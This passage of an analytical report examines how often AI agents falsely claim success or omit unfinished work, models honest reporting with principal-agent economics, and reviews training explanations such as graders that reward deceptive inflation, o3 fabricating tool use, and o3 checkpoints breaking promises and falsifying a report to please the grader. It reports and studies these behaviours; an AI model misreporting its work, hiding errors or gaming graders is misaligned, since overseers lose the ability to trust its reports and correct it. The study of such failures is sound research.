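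Laboratory tests overstate how often agents misreport their work, and field data understate it. Guo and colleagues chose obstacles that would tempt an agent to hide a failure, and OverclaimBench uses tasks long enough for agents to cut corners. Tang and colleagues could count only what developers noticed and complained about. The team that shipped nine unexamined files would not appear in their data, because it believed the agent's report and so did not complain. A judge that reads the whole session can catch some of these cases without a complaint, but omissions are still hard to spot because the judge has to notice that something is missing.

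### The same data with different denominators

The table puts the main results side by side, with several rates for the same data where the published counts allow it.

| Data | Counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unreadable file | Unreported failures | All runs, every one a failure | 62.5% |
| Customer service | False successes | Failed runs | 35.6% |
| Customer service | False successes | All runs | 6.2% |
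| Customer service | False successes | All claims of success | 7.0% |
| File reviews | Overclaims and omissions | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| File reviews | Overclaims and omissions | All reviews | 54.6% |
| File reviews | Overclaims | All claims of a complete review | 52.8% |
| Coding sessions | Misreports that developers objected to | All misalignment episodes | 22.6% |
| Coding sessions | Severe overselling | All sessions | 1.8% |

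A principal who has just read "done" mostly wants to know how often such a claim is false. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail and *m* the share of failed runs that the agent reports as successes. If the agent also reports every successful run as a success, the share of success claims that are false is

*fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*)

In the customer-service data, 17.5% of runs failed, and the agents reported 35.6% of those as successes. By the formula, 7.0% of success claims were false (616 of 8,762). This excludes 361 ambiguous runs; if all of those were false claims too, the figure would be 10.7%. About 11.7% of success claims were false for the airline and the shop combined, compared with 0.4% for the telecoms company.

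For the file reviews, *f* is 67.9% and *m* is 52.8%, counting only explicit overclaims. If every agent that opened all the files also said so, 409 of 775 claims of a complete review (about 53%) were false.

So a claim of success was false about 7% of the time in one study and 53% of the time in the other. Most of this gap comes from the difference in how often the agents failed. If the file reviewers had failed only 17.5% of the time and misreported the same share of their failures, about 10% of their claims would have been false. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, *f* is 1, so every claim of success is false no matter how rarely the agent makes one.

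The choice of denominator also changes how models compare. When they left a review incomplete, Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 misled the user almost equally often, in 75.5% and 75.6% of cases. But Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of its 100 runs and Grok-4.6 in only 18, so over all runs Fable 5 misled the user 40% of the time and Grok-4.6 62%. The rate among incomplete reviews is a better measure of a model's honesty, while the rate over all runs is more useful for choosing an agent for this kind of review.

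The formula may also explain why two sources seem to disagree about difficult tasks. In Advani's app data, agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% of failures on the hardest, which seems to suggest that agents report more honestly on harder work. Ryan Greenblatt reports the opposite impression in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He often gives agents long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and thinks this makes overselling both more common and more visible. Both can be right because agents fail more often at hard tasks, so users can see more false reports there even if agents misreport a smaller share of their failures.

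### Figures from developers and METR

AI companies publish some figures of their own in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the card for engineers, gives the rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

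That is a fourteenfold improvement, yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs in OverclaimBench. The two results cover different kinds of report, a summary of code and an account of which files the agent read, and a model may get much better at one without getting better at the other. OverclaimBench did not include Sonnet 4.6, so it can't show whether Fable 5 also improved at reporting file reviews.

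Anthropic also reviewed 886 internal Mythos 5 sessions. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes six recurring kinds of failure from that review, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. It doesn't give the share of sessions in which these failures occurred.

Newer models can be less honest on some measures. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, because it more often complies when an operator instructs it to assert something it knows to be false. Since these false statements are made on instruction, they are only indirect evidence of how the model reports its own work. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception.

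OpenAI listed "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it saw in coding work by its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, and we can't tell from a ratio how often either model misreports its work.

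According to the same card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. OpenAI also warns that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

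Outsiders have trouble checking such figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. The card did not give the number of test items for an internal test of hallucination.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Your AI agent reports 80% task completion. It fabricated it* quotes METR's May 2026 risk report, which found that agents often made up reasons to do smaller or easier versions of a task, and presented their accomplishments in "much more misleading ways than we expect humans would". On tasks that take a person about eight hours, at least 16% of successful runs involved cheating. An agent that cheats and openly admits it has not misreported, so this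 figure is not a rate of misreporting. But a cheating run that scores as a success can easily lead to a misleading report, because "the task is complete" leaves out the cheating.

METR also collects individual incidents. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports 44 in which agents exceeded their task, deceived the people in charge of them, or both. In one, an agent faked a screenshot. METR rates each incident separately for overreach and for deception, which includes lying to users and erasing evidence (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). The incidents come from public documents, private reports by companies and METR's own tests. Nobody knows how many runs they were drawn from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

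## When honest reporting pays, according to principal-agent theory

Economists treat a report as a strategic choice by someone who knows more than its reader. The reporter's earnings depend on what the reader believes, and a sensible reader allows for this. Economists use principal-agent theory to work out when telling the truth is still the reporter's best choice. They developed the theory for people and firms, so in the first version of the example, the software team hires a human contractor instead of an AI agent to review its 40 files.

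### Claims that cost nothing

The contractor can write "I reviewed all 40 files" just as easily whether or not it is true. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message goes to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing only its own part. In every equilibrium of the model, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

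For example, suppose the contractor has read some share of the files, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The team wants to estimate the share correctly, and the contractor wants the team's estimate to be 10 percentage points too high. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the team's estimate and the estimate that side wants. The team can't rely on exact figures, because if it believed them, a contractor who had read 50% would report 60%.

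The contractor can report honestly using two vaguer messages, "less than 30%" and "more than 30%", to which the team responds with estimates of 15% and 65%. A contractor who has read exactly 30% wants the team to estimate 40%, which is midway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Anyone who has read less prefers the lower estimate, and anyone who has read more prefers the higher one, so both messages are truthful.

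If the contractor wants the estimate to be too high by *b*, the cutoff between the two messages is 1/2 − 2*b*. The cutoff reaches zero when *b* is 25 percentage points, and when *b* is that large or larger, the team learns nothing from the messages. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but the theorem is correct and they supplied a valid proof.

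The contractor's interests often differ even more from the team's. If the fee depends only on the word "done", the contractor benefits from writing "done" after every job, however much work remains. A team that understands this can't tell from the word whether the work is finished.

### Paying to check

The team can also pay to find out what happened. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied what contract two parties should sign when only one sees the outcome and the other must pay for an audit to learn it. In one example, a firm raises money from an investor. Only the firm sees how well its project did, and it would like to report a poor result so it can pay the investor less.

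Without an audit, the firm must owe a fixed sum, because if the payment depended on the result, the firm would report whichever result led to the smallest payment. The contract must also give the firm a reason to ask for an audit after a bad year. If the fixed sum is 50 and the firm bears an audit cost of 5, it must owe the investor less than 45 after an audit. Townsend showed that, if the contract fixes in advance which results lead to an audit, the best contract requires an audit only when the result is below some threshold. This looks much like ordinary debt, where a borrower either pays what it owes or declares bankruptcy and is investigated.

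Unlike a borrower, who gains by reporting a bad result, a contractor paid a fee for finished work gains by reporting success. A team that delegates work should therefore concentrate its checks on claims of success.

The principal need not check every report. Townsend found that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, since an agent no longer gains from lying once the risk of getting caught is high enough. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) reviews later work on random audits, including examples in which the best contract combines large rewards with infrequent inspections.

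### Reading silence as bad news

In a third group of models, the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to Paul Milgrom's 1981 work and to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). The approach's best-known result is that, under certain conditions, everyone except the person with the worst news chooses to disclose.

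Suppose a contractor has read 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 files, each equally likely, and has a log that nobody can alter. The contractor can show the log or keep it private, and earns more if the team believes that more files were read. If contractors never showed their logs, the team would assume the average, 20 files, so a contractor who had read 30 or 40 would do better to show the log. The team would then know that anyone who stayed silent had read 0, 10 or 20 files, or 10 on average, so a contractor who had read 20 would show the log too. The average for those still silent would then be 5, so a contractor who had read 10 would also show it. The team could then conclude that a contractor who stayed silent had read nothing. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

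This process depends on the team knowing that the contractor has a log to show. Suppose that half the time the log is lost through no fault of the contractor. A silent contractor may then have no log, so the process stops early. Contractors with a log show it if they have read at least 20 files. Those who have read 0 or 10 stay silent, and the team can't tell them apart from contractors whose logs were lost. The team's best estimate for a silent contractor is about 16 files, which is more than anyone hiding a log has read.

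Unravelling also requires a sceptical reader. Many reviews in OverclaimBench don't say whether they were complete, and a principal who assumed the worst would ask for the list of opened files before relying on one. An AI agent's prose is cheap talk, since the agent can produce any sentence equally easily. A log that the harness keeps and the agent cannot edit is much closer to the evidence in these economic models.

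### How often checks must catch a false claim

A simple calculation shows how rewards, penalties and checks combine. Suppose an agent has failed at a task and must either admit it or falsely claim success. Its payoff is *h* if it admits failure, 1 if its false claim is accepted, and −*p* if its false claim is caught. Let *q* be the probability that a false claim is caught, taking into account the chance that nobody checks it.

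Admitting failure pays *h*. A false claim pays 1 with probability 1 − *q* and −*p* with probability *q*, so its average payoff is

(1 − *q*) − *qp* = 1 − *q*(1 + *p*)

Honesty pays at least as well if *h* ≥ 1 − *q*(1 + *p*), which rearranges to

*q* ≥ (1 − *h*) / (1 + *p*)

| Payoff for admitting failure (*h*) | Penalty for a caught false claim (*p*) | Share of false claims that checks must catch (*q*) |
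|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10% |

In the top row, an agent gets nothing whether it admits failure or is caught lying, so it gains by lying unless checks catch every false claim. If the penalty for being caught is four times the reward, checks need to catch only 20% of false claims. If admitting failure also earns half the reward, they need to catch only 10%.

Several weak checks can be adequate together. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) notes that if checks catch false claims independently, the chance that a claim escapes all of them is the product of its chances of escaping each. Three independent checks that each catch 10% of false claims together catch about 27%, which is enough for the middle row. Checks that tend to miss the same claims would catch fewer.

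Checks can also reject true claims. If the agent has succeeded but its claim has a probability *e* of wrongly counting as false, claiming success pays 1 − *e*(1 + *p*) on average. Reporting the success truthfully is at least as good as reporting a failure only if

*e* ≤ (1 − *h*) / (1 + *p*)

The same threshold also limits how often checks can wrongly reject true claims. With *h* = 0.5 and *p* = 4, checks must catch at least 10% of false claims and reject no more than 10% of true ones. Very large penalties are risky because they lower this threshold. With *h* = 0 and *p* = 99, catching 1% of false claims is enough, but if the team checks every claim and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones, an agent that has succeeded does better by reporting failure.

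### How much an admission can pay

Raising *h* until an admission is worth almost as much as a success would give an agent more reason to report honestly, but the agent could then collect *h* without trying.

Suppose an attempt costs the agent *c* and succeeds with probability *s*. If the honesty condition holds, the agent reports the result truthfully, so an attempt is worth *s* + (1 − *s*)*h* − *c* on average. Giving up immediately and saying so pays *h*. Trying is at least as good as giving up if

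*s* + (1 − *s*)*h* − *c* ≥ *h*, or *s*(1 − *h*) ≥ *c*

If the chance of success is 60% and effort lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2, *h* can be at most 2/3 for trying to be worth at least as much as giving up. If *h* were 0.8, trying would be worth 0.72, less than the 0.8 from giving up and admitting it. The agent could also skip the work and claim success, but the honesty condition already ensures that this is worth no more than *h*.

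The limit on *h* sets a minimum amount of checking. Since 1 − *h* must be at least *c*/*s*, the lowest possible *q* is *c* / (*s*(1 + *p*)). With the same numbers and a penalty of 4, this is about 7%. For a harder task with a 25% chance of success, *h* can be at most 0.2 and *q* must be at least 16%. So the tasks an agent fails most often need the most effective checks, even though they are often the hardest to check.

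A principal could loosen this limit by paying *h* only for failures that follow a real attempt, but would then have to check some admissions too. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a related problem in a long-term relationship. In its example, a visa officer must work to learn whether an applicant qualifies, and favours one decision whatever the facts. When trust is low, the authority overseeing the officer checks both kinds of decision, because the officer might skip the work and give the less favoured one. As checks confirm that the officer is complying, the authority stops checking the less favoured decisions and concentrates on the favoured ones. By analogy, a principal might check both reported successes and reported failures from a new agent, and later check only reported successes. Another way to reward admissions without rewarding failure at the task is to train the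 agent to write a *confession*, a second report that is rewarded only for honesty.

Some contracts have no provision for admitting failure. Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, model an agent who investigates a question and then reports an answer. More effort is a greater burden on the agent but is more likely to uncover the truth. If the principal eventually learns the truth, the best contract pays only when the report matches it. This encourages both effort and honest reporting of what the agent has found, so the principal gives up nothing by encouraging honesty.

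But the agent in this model must name an answer even when it has found nothing. With four equally likely answers and a payment of 1 for a correct one, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average. An agent allowed to say "I couldn't find out" would therefore have to be paid at least 0.25 to say so rather than guess. The honesty condition gives the same figure, because checking against the answer key exposes three in four guesses and there is no penalty for being caught. This may help explain why agents in the tests by Guo and colleagues hid fewer failures when the researchers stopped requiring an answer in a fixed format.

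### Whether the principal will keep checking

The honesty condition treats *q* as fixed, but the principal has to keep paying for the checks. Suppose a check costs *k* and always catches a false claim, which would otherwise cost the principal *L*. If a share *φ* of success claims is false, checking one at random is worth the cost only if *φL* > *k*. If an uncaught false claim costs 20 times as much as a check, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 5% of success claims are false. A principal who checks only when the expected benefit at that moment exceeds the cost would therefore stop when the agent became honest enough, and the agent would again gain from making false claims.

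One solution is for the principal to commit to checks in advance. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh considers a regulator who sets a pollution limit for a firm without knowing how cleanly the firm can operate. If the regulator can bind itself to both its limits and its inspections, the best policy includes random inspections and rewards truthful firms with looser limits afterwards. If it can bind itself to only one of these, or to neither, then in the equilibrium it prefers, it inspects either with certainty or not at all.

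A regulator that can commit only to limits can still make its inspections credible by promising that, if it skips a required inspection, it will impose a limit so strict that the firm will refuse to operate. The regulator then gains nothing by skipping the inspection. A software team could do something similar by having its release system reject any change without a completed check. It could also have a program choose claims to check at random, which would make it harder for a busy engineer to skip the checks.

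The person who checks an AI agent's work may not be the person who bears the loss if it is wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. The employee gains less from a correct result than the institution does and bears more of the effort. The model covers AI errors and not dishonest reports, but a principal who relies on an employee to check an agent's claims faces the same problem.

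With payoffs from the paper's illustrative example, correcting an AI error is worth 8 to a worker of middling speed, after allowing for the time it takes to redo the task. Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort, measured on the same scale, and catches half of the errors. If the AI system is wrong 35% of the time, a check is worth 0.35 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.4, so the worker checks. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, a check is worth 0.2 and the worker stops. The institution values the same correction at 18.75 and gives the worker's effort a weight of only 0.3. At the 5% error rate, a check is still worth 0.47 to the institution, which exceeds the 0.3 it counts for effort. A rational worker will therefore skip checks that the institution would want, without being lazy or trusting the system too much.

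Huang and colleagues also find that a small improvement in a worker's ability to check can make it worthwhile to switch abruptly from doing every task by hand to delegating every task, even when the worker still misses enough errors for quality to fall. They show how to fit the model to data using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI help, but worked about a third faster with it. Results from one clinician don't show how common this pattern is. Huang and colleagues examine several remedies, and find that paying workers for checking that the employer can observe leads a wider range of workers to check, though the effect depends on the workers' abilities.

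Checking everything without an agent's help can also be wasteful. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal choosing among several options. The agent sees their values for free, but the principal must pay to inspect each one. The agent recommends an option and may lie about its value. If only one option in a large set is good, a principal who searches alone may pay for many inspections, while an agent can identify the good one so that the principal need inspect only that. But if inspections are expensive enough, picking an option without inspecting it can be better than checking the agent's recommendation.

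Neither searching alone nor delegating with one inspection always gets close to the best achievable result. When delegation is free, choosing whichever of two simple approaches does better on average guarantees at least a third of the best result, even if the agent's interests are as unhelpful as possible. This is a worst-case guarantee, so results in ordinary cases may be much better.

### Contracts and bonuses for AI work

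A contract can also target the company that supplies an AI model. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) treats this provider as the agent, which might secretly answer a customer's request with a cheaper model than the customer wants. The customer first sees a cheap, rough measure of quality, such as the length of the answer, and then decides whether to pay for a better one, such as a human evaluation.

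Evaluating a model can cost the customer as much as they would gain from using it. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and gives the customer a benefit of 2, while a bad model costs nothing and is worthless. Only an inspection costing 1 can distinguish them. The customer must pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to cover the provider's cost, which leaves no net gain, even though the good model creates more value than it costs to run.

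With random inspections, the customer can in theory bring the expected cost of inspection close to zero by inspecting ever more rarely and promising the provider ever larger payments when an inspection shows good work. There is no best contract, because a slightly rarer inspection with a larger payment always does better. The honesty condition has the same feature, since *q* can be arbitrarily small if *p* is large enough. Saig and colleagues regard this as unrealistic. They prove that a best contract exists if the customer can't commit to an inspection rate, or if payments after an inspection can't exceed those without one.

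Su's work concerns payments to the AI agent itself. In the model, an agent that receives any bonus for an unchecked claim of success always claims success. Su also simulated a personal assistant that handled 3,000 tasks, running 20 simulations of each of four schemes. The bonus in the second row of the table was half the value of the task. The net value subtracts bonuses and other payments to the agent as if they were cash.

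| Scheme | Tasks completed | Success claims that were false | Net value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus and no checks | 54.4% | 33.3% | 5,269 |
| Bonus for each claimed success, no checks | 54.7% | 33.3% | −3,166 |
| Bonus with checks | 63.2% | 14.8% | −766 |
| Full scheme, with bonuses, checks, long-term rewards and resources matched to tasks | 81.1% | 11.5% | 6,986 |

The unchecked bonus did not meaningfully change the completion rate or the share of false claims, so the principal was paying for claims it would have received anyway. Adding checks made the agent more productive and more honest, but the principal still lost money after paying for the checks and the bonuses. The full scheme did much better, partly because it assigned a stronger model to difficult tasks and granted the permissions they needed, changes that have little to do with honesty.

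These results show what follows from Su's assumptions and are not evidence of how real agents behave. A formula in the simulator sets how often the agent tries to make a false claim. That rate depends on how much checking takes place and how easy the task is to verify, but not on the bonus size, so a bigger bonus could not have produced more false claims.

### Can incentives reach an AI system?

All these models assume that the agent has interests that a reward or penalty can affect. Kolt doubts that AI agents have such interests. Profit sharing works on human agents because people want money, and he sees no reason to assume that software does. Developers could perhaps give AI agents some self-interest, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Agency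 law exists largely to control such conflicts, so it would be odd to create them on purpose.

The main reply is that training reward can take the place of payment, so the honesty condition applies even if the model doesn't want anything. Suppose a developer scores an accepted success claim 1, an admitted failure *h* and a caught false claim −*p*. After a failed attempt, training favours whichever report scores better on average. With *h* = 0.5 and *p* = 4, a false claim averages 0.75 if the grader catches 5% of them, so training favours false claims. If the grader catches 20%, a false claim averages 0 and training favours admissions.

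Two legal scholars whom Kolt quotes, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, lend this reply some support. They write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", and that a penalty deters a robot only if its algorithm takes the penalty into account. On this view, incentives can work on AI agents, but they have to come from the developer during training, not from the customer who receives the report.

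A customer who catches a false claim can refuse to pay the provider or stop using the agent, but neither response changes the model unless the developer uses the incident in later training. Telling a model about incentives may also have little effect. In 240 runs with two real language models, Su found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models completed their tasks. The experiment measured task success, so it does not show whether a warning about penalties would make reports more honest.

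The reply also assumes that what a model learns from its training scores carries over to later work. A grader may catch false claims about software tests far more often than false claims about a long literature search, so the model may not learn to report honestly on both. Training also can't reinforce admissions of failure if the model claims success after every failed attempt.

Kolt also argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation. Rewards alone won't help an agent that can't do a task. This objection applies less clearly to reports. An agent that can't fix a defect may still be able to say so, and a score that penalises false claims would also favour models that reread the test log before reporting. But if the log itself is wrong, penalising the resulting error isn't useful.

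Enforcement raises similar difficulties. A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue for damages or tell others what happened, but Kolt points out that AI agents don't by default value money, freedom or reputation. The lighter workload and threat of dismissal that influence Ahmadzadeh's visa officer would have no effect on such a system. Training an agent to value its own continued operation might make dismissal a real threat, but it could also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. The companies that make AI systems do have money and reputations to lose. Kolt cites the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that this could lead companies to train their systems with such sanctions in mind.

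Kolt's doubts about monitoring are harder to answer because they apply to training as well as to use. AI agents can work too fast and at too large a scale for people to follow, and some of their tasks, such as making business decisions for an online shop, are hard for anyone to evaluate. AI monitors could keep up, but they may fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and people who trust them may check less carefully themselves.

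These problems make *q* low in the honesty condition. Suppose checks catch only 2% of false claims about a task and the penalty is 4. The reward for admitting failure, *h*, must then be at least 0.9 to make honesty worthwhile. But if *h* is above 2/3, an agent with a 60% chance of success and an effort cost of 0.2 does better by giving up than by trying, so no value of *h* secures both effort and honesty. The developer would have to raise the penalty to at least about 16 or check the work better.

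## Why training can reward a false claim of success

The honesty condition takes as given how often a grader catches false claims. A grader that reads only the closing message will catch very few, so training favours whichever message looks best. This is the best-developed explanation of misreporting, but a model might also learn to pursue the grader's approval, pick up a habit of announcing success, or lose track of what it has done. These explanations are compatible, because the first concerns how developers score the work and the others concern what the model ends up doing.

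### Graders that see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of runs and training makes the agent more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Earlier theory assumed that these evaluators see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues assume instead that an evaluator sees only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the run that seems better given that belief. With enough comparisons, training then favours the policy (the agent's way of behaving) that seems best to evaluators, which may not be the policy that is actually best.

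In any run, the evaluator's overestimation is the apparent value minus the true value, or zero if the run is at least as good as it looks. Let *V*(*π*) be the average apparent value of a policy *π*, and *E*(*π*) its average overestimation. The policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy *π*₀ if

*E*(*π*) > *E*(*π*₀) and *V*(*π*) > *V*(*π*₀)

So the evaluator overrates the agent by more than before, which makes the agent look better. The condition does not involve intent.

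Suppose an agent finishes the 40-file review in 60% of runs and stops after 31 files in the rest. A complete review is worth 10 to the team. A partial review is worth 6 if the agent admits the gap, but only 2 if it claims to have read everything, because then nobody looks at the other nine. The evaluator sees only the closing message and believes 90% of claims to have read "all the files" are true.

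| Policy | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the gap when there is one | 8.4 | 7.92 | 0 |
| Always claim a complete review | 6.8 | 9.2 | 2.88 |

The second policy is worse for the team, but training favours it because it looks better. The evaluator would have to be much more sceptical to prevent this, because after a partial review, a false claim outscores an admission as long as the evaluator thinks more than half of such claims are true. Even an evaluator who knew that this agent always claims a complete review, and is right 60% of the time, would value the claim at 6.8 and the admission at 6.

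Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. A policy that maximizes apparent value but not true value must show deceptive inflation, *overjustification*, or both, relative to a policy that maximizes true value but not apparent value. Overjustification means giving up real value so that the evaluator underrates the work less. Their example is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting with an advisor going through last week's work in great detail, leaving no time to discuss next steps.

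In another simulation, an agent installing software could run a command that hides error messages. When the log showed nothing, the simulated evaluator couldn't tell a hidden failure from an installation the agent had never attempted. If the evaluator thought a hidden failure unlikely enough, the agent learned to hide errors. The switch happened exactly where the theory predicted. Telling the training algorithm what the evaluator could not see led to the best policy in three of four tests. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to rule that out.

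These simulations are very small, and Lang and colleagues leave out the case in which the agent reports its own results to the evaluator. That case is probably worse, because an agent needs a special command to hide an error message but can make a false report in one sentence.

Real graders reward false claims of success. In an example from *GAUGE* (2026), a study of automated judges, a simulated customer asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders. The agent got 12 of 13 tool calls right but missed one order, and reported that both modifications "have been completed successfully". Two automated satisfaction scores were 7 out of 7, and a human panel gave the conversation 5.5. A program that compared the shop's records with the correct ones gave it zero.

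Showing the grader more of the run does not necessarily solve this. Advani gave language models the full record of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had finished the task. The models consistently rated failed runs as more likely to be failures when the agent admitted failing than when it falsely claimed success. A developer who used such a model as a grader would reward agents for hiding failure.

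### What o3 said it had done

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, often described actions it had not taken. According to SegmentFault's summary of an investigation by the research lab Transluce, o3 claimed to have used a Python tool, gave a made-up time and pretended to analyse log files. An automated search found 71 cases in which it claimed to have run code on an external laptop. Transluce suggested possible causes including sycophancy, reward hacking and a mismatch between training and use. For OpenAI's reasoning models, it also suspected reinforcement learning that scores only outcomes. If the grader checks only the final answer, a false account of how the model reached it does not affect the score.

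When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task because this earns a high reward in training. In its example, o3 confidently answered questions about images that OpenAI had removed from the prompt. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI knows the training best, but it did not publish the graders or show which of them had rewarded false claims.

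Models may also make false claims because the conditions they are used in differ from those they were trained in. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* links the model's odd behaviour to OpenAI's new training approach, which included reinforcement learning on tool use. In training, the model would often have been correct to say "I ran this in Python", but the claim is false in a conversation where the tool is switched off.

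Halstead and Westover asked a model from the same series to look for factors of 6,340,427 using code that included a comment implying that the number was prime. The model found no factors and often told the user that it had skipped no steps, though it had not done the full search. Without the comment, the model still almost always concluded that the number was prime, but it lied about the search much less often. One possible explanation is that the model claims to have done the work when it is confident that the work would not have changed the answer.

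### Seeking the grader's approval

A model can learn which sentences score well without any concept of a grader. A *reward-seeking* model instead forms beliefs about what the grader rewards and acts on them. The two are hard to tell apart in training because both produce whatever scores well. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model is also indistinguishable in training from one whose goal is to do what its developers intend.

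Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these possibilities by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that followed its developers would therefore change its behavior in the opposite direction from one that followed the grader.

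The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
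| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership objects to lying, but reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The pattern also appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion did not create the behaviour. It broke the promise far less often when told that the grader rewards honesty.

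To check that the effect wasn't limited to honesty, the team tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3, setting the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs. Over the training run, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

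The method also identified models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed a belief and the behaviour changed as a result. However, it comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the released o3 also went through safety training that these versions lacked. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers broader but less direct support. It found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring, which is related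 to misreporting but not the same.

### A habit of announcing success

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a model learns a rule that worked in training but differs from the one its designers intended. In one case, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. When they moved the coin, it still ran to the right.

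The same could happen with reports. If every training run that ended in "done" had really finished the task, then "say done when the task is complete" and "say done at the end" would have earned the same scores, so training would have given the model no reason to prefer the first rule.

Real training includes many failed attempts, so a claim of success doesn't always match the outcome. But even a grader that checks the work flawlessly can encourage false claims of success if it doesn't score the report. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. Six attempts succeed and end with "done". Of the four that fail, two end with "done" and two with an admission of failure. The grader gives 1 for working code and 0 otherwise, so the average score is 0.6. Training weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so it reinforces everything in a successful attempt with a weight of 0.4 and discourages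 everything in a failed one with a weight of 0.6. The net effect is 6 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = +1.2 on "done" and −2 × 0.6 = −1.2 on the admission.

After a failure, the grader penalises a false claim of success and an honest admission of failure equally, so a model that kept success and failure entirely separate would not learn to prefer either. In practice, what a model learns in one situation affects its behaviour in similar ones. A nearly finished task looks a lot like a finished one, so a model that learns to report success on finished tasks can also report it on nearly finished ones.

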